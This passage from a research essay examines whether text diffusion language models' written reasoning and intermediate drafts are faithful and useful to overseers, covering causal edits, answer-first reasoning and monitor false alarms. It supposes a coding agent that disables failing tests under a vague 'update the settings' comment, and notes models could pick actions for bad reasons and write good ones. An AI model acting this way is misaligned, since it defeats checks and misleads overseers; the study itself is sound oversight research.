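Such reversals are more common than they appeared from Gao's two runs. Asaria and colleagues counted 4,524 in the 600 generations, with a mean of 7.5 per generation and a median of 2. The reversals make little difference to the overall statistics, since the 220 generations without them gave similar correlations, but one reversal could matter a great deal when an overseer wants to explain a single answer. Overseers could address this by logging every change at each position, along with its probabilities. A full log would also catch cases such as a digit that DiffusionGemma used for later calculations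 and then overwrote.

Even a perfect log would not rule out a common cause behind the written reasoning and the answer. In the squares run, the reasoning may have led the model to 8, or the network may have worked out the count in its hidden activations and then produced both the reasoning and the answer from it. Both processes can produce the same drafts.

### Testing for cause

To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to change part of a draft and let the model continue. In the squares run, a researcher could pause the model once the reasoning contains the number 28, the root of the largest square, and replace it with 29. If 400 doesn't count, there are nine squares from 21² to 29². After many reruns with different random seeds, the effect of the change is

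P(answer is 9 | 28 replaced by 29) − P(answer is 9 | draft unchanged)

A clearly positive effect would show that the model uses the written number. An effect near zero would suggest that the answer comes from somewhere else, such as a separate calculation from the prompt. An equally useful reverse experiment would fix the answer at 9 and test whether the reasoning changes to fit it. The reasoning and the answer could influence each other in the same canvas.

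The researcher has to edit the vectors as well as the canvas, because otherwise the vectors would still carry the 28. The researcher also has to keep the 29 in place at every later step, since the model could change it back. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes the same difficulty with ordinary chains of thought, where models often bring back an idea after someone has removed it. That paper measures the importance of a sentence by resampling the chain from that point on and comparing the answers with and without the sentence. A second version of the measure compares only chains in which the idea never comes back.

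In the letter-shift and palindrome experiments, intervening by editing the probabilities changed what the model wrote. Engels and colleagues didn't intervene in the case studies described here. They list two intervention methods as open problems: resampling from intermediate steps, and activation patching across steps (copying hidden activations from one run into another).

Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TimeROME-DLM*, have done activation patching on LLaDA, to find out where the model retrieves facts. They ran each question three times:

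- In the clean run, they recorded the activations at every layer and step.
- In the corrupted run, they added noise to the name of the person or thing in question, so that the model could no longer recover the fact.
- In the patched run, they kept the noise but restored the clean activations for the name at one layer and one step.

They then measured how much the patch raised the log-probability of the right answer at later steps. Averaged over eight facts, the effect was strongest at layers 8 to 19 of 32, early in the eight-step process. LLaDA passes only tokens between steps, so a patch can influence later steps only through the tokens it leads the sampler to commit. In a model like this, a causal test on activations can therefore point to tokens that an overseer can read in the drafts.

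Yao and colleagues used the results to make LLaDA forget certain facts by editing its activations as it ran. However, an edit at a single early step had less than half the effect of the same edit at every step.

Such tests also require a lot of computation. A block with 256 positions and 12 steps has 3,072 places to make a single edit, and rerunning each edit 20 times would take more than 60,000 runs. Researchers need a way to decide which edits to try that takes less computation. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) uses gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes. The method estimates how much each prompt word supports the output at each layer and step. Aswal and Hudelot tested it on a small masked model with 355 million parameters, and they present the results as hypotheses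 for interventions to confirm.

One of their experiments shows why that confirmation is necessary. The model had to follow a chain of facts to choose between two answers. The estimated support fell on the correct chain about as often in the 69 failed runs as in the 286 successful ones. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the model found the right facts even when it answered wrongly, and that its errors came from how it used them.

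## Working that appears in drafts and is gone from the final text

Drafts can contain text that the model removes before it finishes. Much of it will be abandoned guesses and corrected mistakes. Some may be intermediate working that the answer depended on, and DiffusionGemma has produced one apparent example.

### A digit that turns into "Gold"

Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. They also told the model to write "Gold" in place of the last digit of any number ending in 3. The model therefore has to print "Gold" but still use the 3 when it calculates the next numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro can't do this task without a chain of thought.

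Suppose the sequence starts with 6 and 7 (these numbers are invented). It continues 13, 20, 33, 53, 86, 139. When DiffusionGemma succeeded, it often went through stages like these:

| Stage | Top predictions |
|---|---|
| Early terms settle | 6, 7, 13, 20, 33, … |
| Later terms settle | 6, 7, 13, 20, 33, 53, 86, 139 |
| Final digits change | 6, 7, 1Gold, 20, 3Gold, 5Gold, 86, 139 |

Calculating 20 (7 + 13) and 33 (13 + 20) requires the number 13, which appears in the finished text only as "1Gold". Little is lost here, since anyone with the prompt knows that "Gold" stands for 3. An overseer should worry more about working that can't be reconstructed from the prompt or the answer.

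Sometimes the replacement fails because "gold" becomes the second or third most likely token but never overtakes the 3. Engels and colleagues suspect the cause is the same lock-in as in the squares task. A failed run breaks the rule but leaves the 3 in the finished text, so it is easier to follow than a successful run.

Engels and colleagues call the 3 "causally necessary" for the later terms. They infer this from the order in which the top predictions changed, and they didn't edit the digit to test it. The same order could arise if the network worked out every term in its hidden activations from the two starting numbers, with the written 3s as a by-product. For example, 33 is 2 × 6 + 3 × 7, and 86 is 5 × 6 + 8 × 7.

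Two edits would help to show whether the model uses the written digit. A researcher could change 13 to 14 and hold it there, as in the test proposed for the squares run. If the model uses the digit, it should continue with 21, 35, 56, 91 and 147. The researcher could also put "Gold" in place from the start. If the later terms still came out right, the model wouldn't need the 3, even if it normally uses it. The letter-shift experiment makes it plausible that the model uses the digit.

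### Correct answers that disappear

In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that correct answers often appeared partway through generation and were then replaced by wrong ones, a pattern they call temporal oscillation. They tested two early masked models, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5, on four mathematics benchmarks and read the answer in the predicted draft at every step.

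The table gives accuracy in per cent for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, with responses of 128 tokens:

| Benchmark | Right at the end | Right at one or more steps | Right after voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 68.5 | 80.5 | 70.1 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 27.4 | 40.2 | 28.4 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 84.0 | 91.3 | 86.0 |
| Countdown (reach a target number) | 20.3 | 28.1 | 25.0 |

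LLaDA-1.5 showed similar gaps. With responses of 512 tokens, LLaDA-8B-Instruct's gap on GSM8K shrank from 12 points to about 2, but on MATH500 it was still above 11.

In one example, a lemonade stand takes in 4 dollars an hour and spends 2 dollars an hour on supplies. At step 54, the draft correctly subtracted 2 from 4 to get a profit of 2 dollars. By step 61, the cost had changed to 3 but the answer hadn't changed, so the draft contained the false equation 4 − 3 = 2. At step 62, the model resolved the contradiction by changing the answer to 1. The final text contains the wrong cost and a subtraction that follows from it, while a log of the drafts shows where the error came in.

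Since LLaDA can't change committed tokens, the lost answers must have been predictions that the sampler never committed in full, so they are limited evidence of the model's knowledge. The "one or more steps" column also counts a question as correct if the right answer appears at any of 64 steps, so a model that alternates between two answers gets credit if either is right. An overseer without the answer key wouldn't know which draft was right.

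Wang and colleagues built two methods to exploit the oscillation, and the first gives an idea of how much an overseer could recover. It takes a weighted vote over the drafts and picks the answer a with the highest

Σ f(t) · [1 if the draft at step t gives a, otherwise 0]

Weighting all drafts equally slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K, probably because early drafts are often wrong. The best weights grew exponentially, so that the last draft counted nearly 150 times as much as the first. With these weights, voting recovered only 1.6 of the 12 points on GSM8K but 4.7 of the 7.8 on Countdown.

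The second method trains the model to change its answer less. It groups drafts that give the same answer and calculates the entropy of the groups. If eight of ten equally weighted drafts for the pens example give 14 and two give 12, the entropy is 0.50, and if all ten agree, it is 0. Rewarding low entropy, which doesn't require correct answers, raised accuracy on Countdown by an average of 24.7 points. But a model can be consistently wrong. On Sudoku, where fewer than 5% of the intermediate answers were right, the reward helped little at shorter lengths and reduced accuracy from 5.5% to 3.3% at 512 tokens.

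Entropy was generally lower on questions that the models got right, so an overseer can treat frequent changes of answer as a sign that the result is unreliable. A later paper, *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), also derives uncertainty signals from intermediate text and remasking. How useful such signals are may depend on the task. Asaria and colleagues found that in DiffusionGemma, low entropy at acceptance predicted correct answers on school mathematics but not on factual questions.

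The oscillation results date from 2025 and come from models with 8 billion parameters. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) restates them without repeating the experiment, and no one seems to have made an equivalent measurement for DiffusionGemma.

*Know When to Hold 'em* (Nafez and Henderson, 2026) provides the closest later evidence, from three small models that, like DiffusionGemma, use random tokens as noise. When every position had to take the model's top prediction at each step, the models were still changing 173 to 270 of 512 positions after 20 steps. They were also no better at preserving correct tokens than at repairing corrupted ones. Nafez and Henderson attribute this to training, which penalises wrong predictions heavily at corrupted positions but hardly at all at clean ones. An extra training term cut the changes to between 3 and 11 positions per step. Ordinary samplers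 partly hide the problem because they act on only a few of the model's predictions at a time.

### How often DiffusionGemma takes tokens back

DiffusionGemma is much steadier at its default settings. Asaria and colleagues counted 4,524 withdrawals of accepted tokens in 600 generations, but the withdrawals were unevenly spread. There were none in 220 of the generations, and the other 380 averaged about 12 each. The median across all 600 was 2, so at least 96% of the withdrawals came from half of the generations.

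A withdrawal doesn't always change the text, because the sampler may accept the same token again later. In *RES*, Pynadath, Perez-Nieves and colleagues (2026) measured actual changes and found that 97% to 99% of accepted positions kept their token permanently.

Pynadath and colleagues also tested whether the changes affect accuracy, by freezing every token as soon as the sampler accepted it. At the default setting the sampler already behaves much like a frozen one, but operators can make the model faster by raising the entropy limit. As the limit rose, average accuracy on two programming benchmarks and one science benchmark fell from 73% to 20% with freezing, and stayed near 70% without it. At fast settings the model therefore depends on being able to replace tokens it has accepted. Most of the replaced tokens were presumably mistakes, but freezing would also have stopped any replacement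 like the one in the "Gold" task, so the experiment can't show how much each kind of replacement contributed to accuracy.

These counts cover only tokens that reached the canvas. The top prediction at a position can change many times before the sampler accepts a token there. Engels and colleagues were tracking top predictions when they saw the 3 change to "Gold".

### Guesses, errors and working

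Removed text can have played three different roles, which differ in what would happen if someone deleted the text early in the run:

| Role | Possible example | Effect of deleting it early |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded guess | The 12 in the pens sum | None |
| Corrected error | The 9 in the squares run | Little, since the model would have replaced it anyway |
| Working the answer depended on | The 3 in the "Gold" task | Later text changes or becomes wrong |

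Unlike a discarded guess, a corrected error is something the model had begun to treat as part of the text and then replaced because it conflicted with something else. In the squares run, a researcher could delete the list of squares and see whether the 9 stayed. If it did, the list had probably prompted the correction.

The roles can overlap, because an error may shape other text before the model corrects it. It can also be hard to tell which role a piece of text played. In the palindrome run, the sentence about leaves looks like a corrected error, since it wasn't a palindrome. But the experiment in *does diffusiongemma do latent reasoning* deleted the probability of the winning sentence, not the leaves sentence, so we don't know whether the leaves sentence helped produce the winning one.

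Suppose a user asks DiffusionGemma, working as a coding agent, to fix a program that fails its tests. At step 4, a comment in the predicted draft reads "disable the tests". In the finished block, the comment reads "update the settings", and the code below it changes a settings file.

The phrase may have been a common way to continue a sentence about failing tests, which the model guessed and then discarded, with no code relying on it. Or the model may have begun to write code that disabled the tests, then replaced both the code and the comment after taking account of an instruction to leave the tests alone. Or the settings change may itself disable the tests, in which case the phrase accurately described the code until the model replaced it with a vaguer one.

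An overseer should first check whether the tests still run. If they don't, the finished code is a problem whether or not the phrase contributed. To test whether it did, a researcher could restart the model from step 4 a hundred times with the phrase intact, and a hundred times with "repair the parser" held in its place. Suppose the code disables the tests in 80 of the unedited runs. If it does so in only 10 of the edited runs, the phrase was part of the working. If it does so in 78, the phrase had little influence, though it still accurately indicated what the model was doing. The plan must then have been somewhere else, such as in the code or the hidden activations.

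If the code almost never disables the tests in either set of runs, the phrase was probably a guess or a corrected error. The other drafts can help show which. If code for disabling the tests appeared and disappeared with the phrase, that would suggest the model had started to act on the idea. An overseer might want to know about that even though the final code is harmless, especially if it recurs with other random seeds.

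The timing of the edit matters too. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) remasked tokens partway through LLaDA's runs and found that the outcome was most sensitive to remasking in a window after the earliest one. A single edit at the wrong step could therefore miss a real effect.

Editing a draft's text can't test all of the computation that accompanied it. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that positions the model predicts but doesn't decode still have hidden representations that other positions can use during the same step. A discarded guess may therefore be a visible trace of a calculation that helped produce the answer. To test that, researchers would have to edit the activations.

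### False alarms

Random filler is the simplest source of false alarms. Over 12 steps, DiffusionGemma's canvas can contain up to 256 × 12 = 3,072 random tokens. A filter that searches for 100 alarming tokens would get up to

3,072 · 100 / 262,144 ≈ 1.2

chance matches per block, or about 38 over the 390 passes of a typical competition mathematics problem. Searching the predicted drafts, or only accepted tokens, avoids this.

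Predicted drafts can produce false alarms of their own through sequence smearing, when the top tokens at neighbouring positions belong to different sentences. Suppose the model is considering three:

| Candidate | Probability |
|---|---|
| delete the temporary files | 40% |
| rename the user files | 30% |
| copy the user files | 30% |

"Delete" is the most likely first word, at 40%, and "user" is the most likely third word, at 60%. The predicted draft takes the most likely word at each position, so it reads "delete the user files", which is not one of the candidates. Words can also appear out of order. For example, "delete the user files" may appear one step before the "never" that belongs in front of it.

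The number of drafts makes false alarms more likely. If a monitor wrongly flagged one draft in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about a third of those 390-pass problems. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring drafts are similar. Engels and colleagues still list giving monitors the intermediate tokens as an open problem, so nobody can yet say how much lower.

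A monitor could ignore phrases that appear in only one or two drafts. That would remove many false alarms and still catch cases like the 3 in the "Gold" task, which stayed until the later terms had settled. But it could miss working that takes effect faster, such as the H in the letter-shift experiment, which changed the answer after a single step.

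## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

A model can settle on an answer first and then write reasoning that leads to it. An overseer who reads that reasoning assumes it contributed to the answer, but it may look sensible and still reveal nothing about why the model gave the answer. Text diffusion models have more opportunity to settle on the answer first than autoregressive ones, because they can write the end of a text before the middle.

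### Faithful and post-hoc reasoning

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, make this more precise. Whatever information decides the answer should travel from the prompt P into the chain of thought C, and from there to the answer A:

P → C → A

In an unfaithful case, some of that information passes directly from P to A. Jia and colleagues set three conditions for faithful reasoning. The examples in the table use the pens sum.

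| Condition | Definition | In the pens example |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | H(A given C) is low: the reasoning leaves little doubt about the answer | "(3 + 4) × 2" determines 14 |
| Completeness | I(P; A given C) is near zero: once we know the reasoning, the prompt adds nothing about the answer | Fails if the prompt mentions that a professor guessed 15, and the model answers 15 without mentioning the professor |
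| Necessity | Changing C changes A | Changing the 3 to a 5 in the reasoning changes the answer to 18 |

H is entropy, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A chain of thought can meet one condition and fail another. For instance, the model might write out the sum correctly even though it got 14 directly from the prompt. Establishing necessity takes an experiment that changes the reasoning, so reading transcripts is not enough.

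Post-hoc reasoning fails the necessity condition. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines post-hoc reasoning as steps a model constructs afterwards to justify a predetermined answer, and treats reasoning with gaps or contradictions as a separate problem. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this answer the "pre-committed answer".

Post-hoc reasoning can be valid, as when a teacher who already knows the answer to a problem writes out a correct solution. The danger for oversight is that a model could choose an action for a bad reason and then write down a good one.

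### An answer that comes first

When an autoregressive model reasons before answering, it doesn't write the answer until the reasoning is finished, so any earlier decision stays in its hidden activations. A diffusion model has positions for the answer on its canvas from the first denoising step. It predicts tokens for those positions at every step, and the sampler can commit those predictions while the reasoning before them is still masked.

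*Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LLaDA. In the problem, Kylar wants to buy 16 glasses. A glass costs $5, but every second one costs 60% of that, so the correct total is 8 × $5 + 8 × $3 = $64.

| Step | What the canvas contains |
|---|---|
| 10 | The answer, 48, at the end, and masks almost everywhere else |
| 20 | The sum 30 + 18 = 48, just above the answer |
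| 40 | The first word, and a sentence introducing the total |
| 127 | The complete solution |

The finished text gives the cost of the eight full-price glasses as 6 × 5 = 30 dollars. It then gives 60% of 5 dollars as 3.60 and multiplies that by 5 to get 18, for a total of 48. These errors can't have produced the 48, because LLaDA had already committed that number when it wrote them, and it can't change committed tokens. Someone who read only the finished text would wrongly blame the errors for the total. The number may have come from a misreading of the question, since 16 glasses would cost 48 dollars if all of them were discounted.

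The sampler's settings strongly affect how often the answer is settled before the reasoning is written. Horvitz and colleagues gave LLaDA 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with room for 128 tokens. When the sampler could fill positions in any order, the answer appeared at step 17 on average, and accuracy was 53%. When it had to finish one block of 32 positions before starting the next, the answer appeared at step 83 on average, and accuracy was 77%. Some of the difference comes from length, because the responses were about a third shorter when the sampler could fill positions in any order.

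Horvitz and colleagues also deliberately produced post-hoc reasoning. For 1,419 training questions that LLaDA had answered wrongly, they put the right answer on the canvas and let the model fill in the rest. Two other models rated 38% and 43% of the resulting solutions as correct. The team then had the base version of LLaDA write solutions this way for the whole GSM8K training set, and trained it on them. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 66.1%, slightly higher than the 64.6% it reached when trained on solutions written by people.

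So an overseer can't count on post-hoc reasoning being poor, though its flaws sometimes reveal that the answer came first. In one failed case, the reasoning showed that the cheapest flour would cost 40 dollars, but the text ended with 50, the answer the model had been given.

DiffusionGemma is less exposed to this problem when it reasons at length. It writes block by block, so it finishes the early blocks of a long chain of thought before it starts the block that will hold the answer. The answer can come before the reasoning only when both are in the same block, such as the last block of a long response or the only block of a short one. Engels and colleagues tested monitors on responses that ran over several blocks, and acknowledge that they may have missed problems that occur within a single block.

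### How early the right answer appears

In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how soon the right answer appears in LLaDA-8B's predicted drafts. At each step they checked whether the model's top guesses matched the correct answer, and recorded the first match. They compared the low-confidence remasking sampler, which keeps the model's most confident predictions, with the random remasking sampler, which keeps predictions at random positions. In some runs they also placed "Answer:" on the canvas in advance to mark where the answer should go.

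| Sampler, on GSM8K | "Answer:" in place | First match within a quarter of the steps | First match within half of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence, blocks of 32 | No | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Low-confidence, blocks of 32 | Yes | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random, one block of 256 | No | 88.5% | 97.2% |

These percentages cover only the responses that ended with the right answer, so the paper's abstract goes too far in reporting the highest one as the share of questions that the model can get right in half the steps. With random remasking, the model got 63.8% of the questions right in a separate test with shorter responses. At that accuracy, 97.2% of the correct responses would be about 62% of all questions. The percentages also leave out every case like Kylar's glasses, in which the model settles early on a wrong answer.

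A first match may also not last. An answer that led for one step and then disappeared for fifty would still count from its first appearance, and LLaDA's answers do oscillate in this way. However, Li and colleagues found that answer tokens changed much less often than reasoning tokens and settled earlier.

The comparison between samplers also doesn't isolate the effect of random remasking, because the block lengths differ too. With blocks of 32, the first half of the response is complete after half of the steps, and the end is still fully masked. With a single block of 256 and random positions, half of the positions throughout the text are filled by then, including the position of a one-token answer about half of the time. Since committed tokens can't change and only correct responses count, roughly half of the one-token answers must have appeared by that point, whatever the model had worked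 out.

The "Answer:" marker may account for some of the jump from 24.2% to 75.8% simply by fixing where the answer goes. Without the marker, the model may favour a particular answer before its position in the text is settled. But the marker may also prompt the model to answer sooner than it otherwise would.

Li and colleagues used their finding to build Prophet, a rule for stopping early. At each step it takes the difference between the two highest logits at each answer position:

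g = (highest logit) − (second-highest logit)

If the average of g over the answer positions reaches a threshold, the model fills all the remaining masks at once and stops. The threshold is 7.5 in the first third of the run, 5 in the middle third and 2.5 in the last. A difference of 7.5 means the top guess is about 1,800 times as likely as the runner-up, and a difference of 2.5 means it is about 12 times as likely.

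Prophet is a better test than the first matches because it applies to every question and doesn't use the right answers. On GSM8K, LLaDA stopped after about 160 of 256 steps on average and scored 77.9%, compared with 77.1% for the full run. Dream's score was also nearly unchanged. Programming tasks allowed smaller savings, and LLaDA lost 3.3 points on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. (Stopping early also leaves an overseer with fewer drafts.)

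These results show that the last steps often don't change the answer, but not that the model ignored its reasoning. With blocks of 32 tokens and one token per step, 160 steps complete five of the eight blocks. Those 160 tokens are enough for the working of many school problems, so the model may have finished the calculation and used its result as the answer.

### When the answer becomes final

A stricter approach compares when the answer and the reasoning commit. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, call a response answer-first if the answer commits before the median token of the reasoning above it. With a 512-position canvas, 73.9% of LLaDA-8B's responses to competition problems from MATH-500 were answer-first. The answer typically committed 23% of the way through the run, and the median reasoning token committed halfway through.

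On GSM8K the rate was only 15.9%. Telling LLaDA to think step by step raised the rate to 24.5% and slightly lowered accuracy, so asking for reasoning can produce more reasoning that comes after the answer.

Yeom and colleagues also measured the share of the reasoning on MATH-500 that committed after the answer, which they call backfill. It depended heavily on the size of the canvas:

| Canvas | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
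|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80% | 84% | 2% |
| 512 | 77% | 80% | 2% |
| 768 | 46% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 1,024 | 2% | 6% | 1% |

On the same questions, the same LLaDA model goes from writing most of its reasoning after the answer to writing almost none of it afterward. Dream hardly backfills, perhaps because it started out as an autoregressive model, but the two models also differ in other ways.

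*HiLo-RD* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the effect of canvas size. It examines 155 cases in which a masked model answered wrongly with 512 positions but correctly with 1,024. With the smaller canvas, the model committed part of an answer near the end before completing the reasoning in between. Just before that, the network's attention was concentrated near the end of the canvas. Adding 512 masks to the same unfinished draft weakened this concentration, and delaying commitments near the end allowed the model to recover without a larger canvas. Because the cases were picked for this pattern, they can't show how common it is.

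A model that settles on an answer early might have been able to give it without any reasoning, or it might have answered too soon and would have changed its answer after writing the reasoning. Yeom and colleagues tested this with 640 multiple-choice versions of GSM8K questions. They reserved one position for the answer and prevented the model from filling it until about halfway through the run. For comparison, they delayed a single reasoning token that the model would otherwise have committed at about the same time as the answer.

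| Model | Accuracy with no delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models, and more than delaying the other token did. In LLaDA-8B, it changed 4.5% of the answers from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. For these questions, the text already written at the halfway point evidently affected the answer. For the other 94% or so, the delay did not change whether the answer was correct, which could mean that the answer was settled within the first few steps.

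Yeom and colleagues warn against treating an early answer as a guess. Every step is a full pass through the network that uses the whole question, so an answer that commits after several steps has already had several passes of computation. The order in which text commits doesn't show when the network finished an internal calculation. They also found that reserving a position for the answer changed the order. On MATH-500, Dream's answers committed 42% of the way through a run without a reserved position, but less than 1% of the way through with one. Li and colleagues' "Answer:" marker may well have had the same effect.

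Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, found that LLaDA's answers appear later when the arithmetic is harder. In their problems, the model had to find a few numbers in a distracting text and use them to calculate the result of a formula. They told LLaDA to put its answer before its reasoning, and recorded the step, out of 256, at which the whole answer was on the canvas.

| Formula | Usual sampler | Sampler forced to go left to right |
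|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10 | 10 |
| X + Y − Z | 13 | 10 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 63 | 12 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 203 | 13 |

With the usual sampler, then, LLaDA wrote most of the reasoning for the hardest formula before the answer, despite the instruction to put the answer first. Yu and colleagues think this is why the instruction hardly hurts LLaDA. Across three benchmarks, its accuracy fell by at most 14%, while the accuracy of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model, fell by up to 67%. But LLaDA's drop would also be small if it made little use of its reasoning in either order.

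The timings don't settle this either, because an answer can come late when the model is unsure of it, even if the reasoning didn't help. The sampler delays tokens the model is unsure about. On problems with the hardest formula, LLaDA's confidence in the answer tokens averaged about 55%, compared with 99% for simple addition, and it got only one problem right. Difficulty isn't the only influence on timing, since LLaDA-8B put the answer first far more often on MATH-500 than on the easier GSM8K.

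### Corrupting the reasoning

The team behind the letter-shift experiment tested necessity directly in DiffusionGemma. They used four families of problems:

- puzzles with a tempting wrong answer (in a famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and many people say that the ball costs 10 cents);
- counting problems;
- hard arithmetic;
- chains in which the model computes something and then transforms the result.

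For each problem, they replaced a fraction of the reasoning positions with random tokens and held those tokens in place at every later step. They compared the resulting answer with the one the model gave when its own reasoning was held in place. The flip rate is the share of runs in which the answer changed, averaged over the several fractions tested. They also recorded the step after which the answer stopped changing, and had three language models rate each problem's difficulty.

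The answer settled early on easy problems, and corrupting the reasoning seldom changed it. On harder problems, the answer settled later, and corrupting the reasoning changed it more often. When corruption seldom changed the answer, the answer's entropy fell before the reasoning's, but when corruption often changed it, the answer's entropy stayed high until the reasoning had settled.

This is the best evidence so far that DiffusionGemma uses the reasoning it writes, at least on problems that need it. It also supports Korbak's argument from necessity, which is about tasks too long for a model to do without writing anything down. On easy problems the reasoning often doesn't affect the answer, but an overseer can usually check those answers in other ways.

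Still, an answer can flip even if the model wasn't using the content of the reasoning. Random tokens may disrupt the model's processing as well as remove information, and a low-confidence answer will change more easily after any disturbance. Corrupting an equal amount of irrelevant text would show how much of the flip rate comes from disruption alone.

A low flip rate is ambiguous too. It may understate how much the answer depends on the reasoning if the experimenters didn't also edit the self-conditioning vectors. Models can also compensate for damaged reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, disrupted the reasoning of several autoregressive models in seven ways and found that they generally recovered, often by generating text that questioned the altered reasoning.

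*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which links the causal role of a chain of thought to the difficulty of the task, has an example that separates the possibilities. Someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The experimenter changes the reasoning so that she buys 7 and has 12. An autoregressive model might then:

- continue with 8 apples, as if it had never read the altered line;
- point out that the problem says 3, and return to 8;
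- continue with 12.

A flip rate would count the first two as the same result, although in the second the model clearly read the line. A diffusion log could help distinguish them. If the answer moved to 12 for a few steps and then back to 8, the altered text had an effect, even though the final answer didn't change.

Other measures of necessity can also mislead. Jia and colleagues compared two autoregressive models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Yet DeepSeek scored higher on a measure of how far the answer shifts when the model can't see its reasoning. Qwen scored higher on a gradient-based measure, consistent with the acknowledgment rates.

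### Looking for the answer in hidden activations

An answer could also be settled in the hidden activations before it appears in any draft. In *Fast & Faithful*, Aggarwal, Pathak and Gadde looked for signs of this in LLaDA-8B and asked whether caching activations between steps would interfere with those signs. They had the model solve GSM8K problems in 64 steps. At each step, they averaged the last layer's activations over all positions and trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from that average whether the final answer would be correct.

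| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA's own accuracy | 39.7% | 36.8% |
| Probe, average over the first 32 steps | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| Probe, average over the last 32 steps | 73.0% | 69.5% |
| Probe, last step | 83.5% | 76.0% |

Aggarwal and colleagues compare the early figures with the 50% expected from random guessing, and conclude that information about correctness emerges early. But LLaDA got most of these problems wrong. If the test questions had the same mix of right and wrong answers, a probe that always predicted "wrong" would score 60.3% without caching and 63.2% with it. Compared with those scores, the early signal is very weak, though the later one is clear.

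Even a strong early signal wouldn't show that the answer was settled, because the probe only predicts whether the model will answer correctly, and it could do that by detecting easy questions. A second kind of probe, which predicted the number itself, did worse at every step than guessing the average answer. The answer may still have been in the activations in a form that a linear probe on averaged vectors can't detect.

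Aggarwal and colleagues' definition of faithfulness also requires that changing an intermediate state changes the output in a sensible way. They proposed a test of this but left it for future work, so their results don't support the claim that caching largely preserves the causal link between the intermediate states and the answer. LLaDA's accuracy in their set-up was also about half of what Li and colleagues measured on the same benchmark, so the results may not apply when the model works properly.

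### Autoregressive models also decide early

Autoregressive models also reason post hoc, so the problem isn't specific to diffusion models. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted reasoning models after every sentence and made them answer immediately. Qwen3-4B changed its answer at some point in only 32% of queries, and it wrote another 760 tokens of reasoning on average after the last change.

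As with DiffusionGemma, the result depends heavily on the task. If we ignore brief changes of answer, Qwen3-4B kept the answer it would have given without reasoning in 99% of cases where it had to choose a software tool, 67% of multiple-choice questions, and only 24% of problems with a numerical answer. On harder tests, including AIME 2026, 32% to 67% of the reasoning still came after the last change of answer. Some of that text may have been checking, which is useful even when it finds no mistake.

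It is hard to tell from these figures which kind of model settles on an answer earlier. Datta and colleagues recorded what a model would answer if stopped, while Yeom and colleagues recorded when an answer became permanent. The two studies also used different models and questions.

The two kinds of model do differ in how easily an overseer can detect an early decision. With an autoregressive model it takes an extra answer for every sentence of reasoning, so a chain of 100 sentences needs about 100 of them. A diffusion model predicts the answer positions at every step anyway. Horvitz and colleagues marked those positions in advance and added up their entropies:

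H(whole answer) ≤ H(first answer token) + H(second answer token) + …

The sum is an upper limit on the model's uncertainty about the answer as a whole. When the sum fell below a threshold, LLaDA could skip the remaining reasoning on GSM8K, which made it 1.3 times as fast and lowered its accuracy by less than one point.

Partway through a solution, the probability LLaDA gave to the right answer was a better guide to whether it would succeed than the score from a separate model built to grade reasoning. When Horvitz and colleagues cut off the reasoning of two autoregressive models in the same way, their probabilities for the right answer were much less informative until late in the text.

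An overseer with a saved log can find where the answer ended up and trace that position back through the predicted drafts, allowing for text that shifted sideways. This avoids having to mark the positions beforehand, which could itself make the model settle on an answer earlier. In a plain masked model, the overseer can then discount any reasoning that was committed after the answer, but in DiffusionGemma that reasoning may already have influenced the answer through the vectors.

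An answer that appears late is harder to interpret, because it may not depend on the reasoning before it. Autoregressive models that reason before they answer always write the answer last, yet Datta and colleagues found that much of their reasoning makes no difference to the answer.

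## How well monitors that read text do on a diffusion model

A monitor may learn what it needs to know from a model's written reasoning even if part of that reasoning had no effect on the model's answer. Researchers can measure this by setting up a situation in which they know what influenced the model, showing the model's text to a monitor, and counting how often the monitor correctly identifies that influence.

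Engels and colleagues compared how monitorable DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 are, using tests that Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI released in December 2025, and found the two models similar. Their monitor read only finished text, so the experiment can't show whether reading the intermediate drafts would have helped.

### Three kinds of test

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) divides the tests into intervention, process and outcome-property tests.

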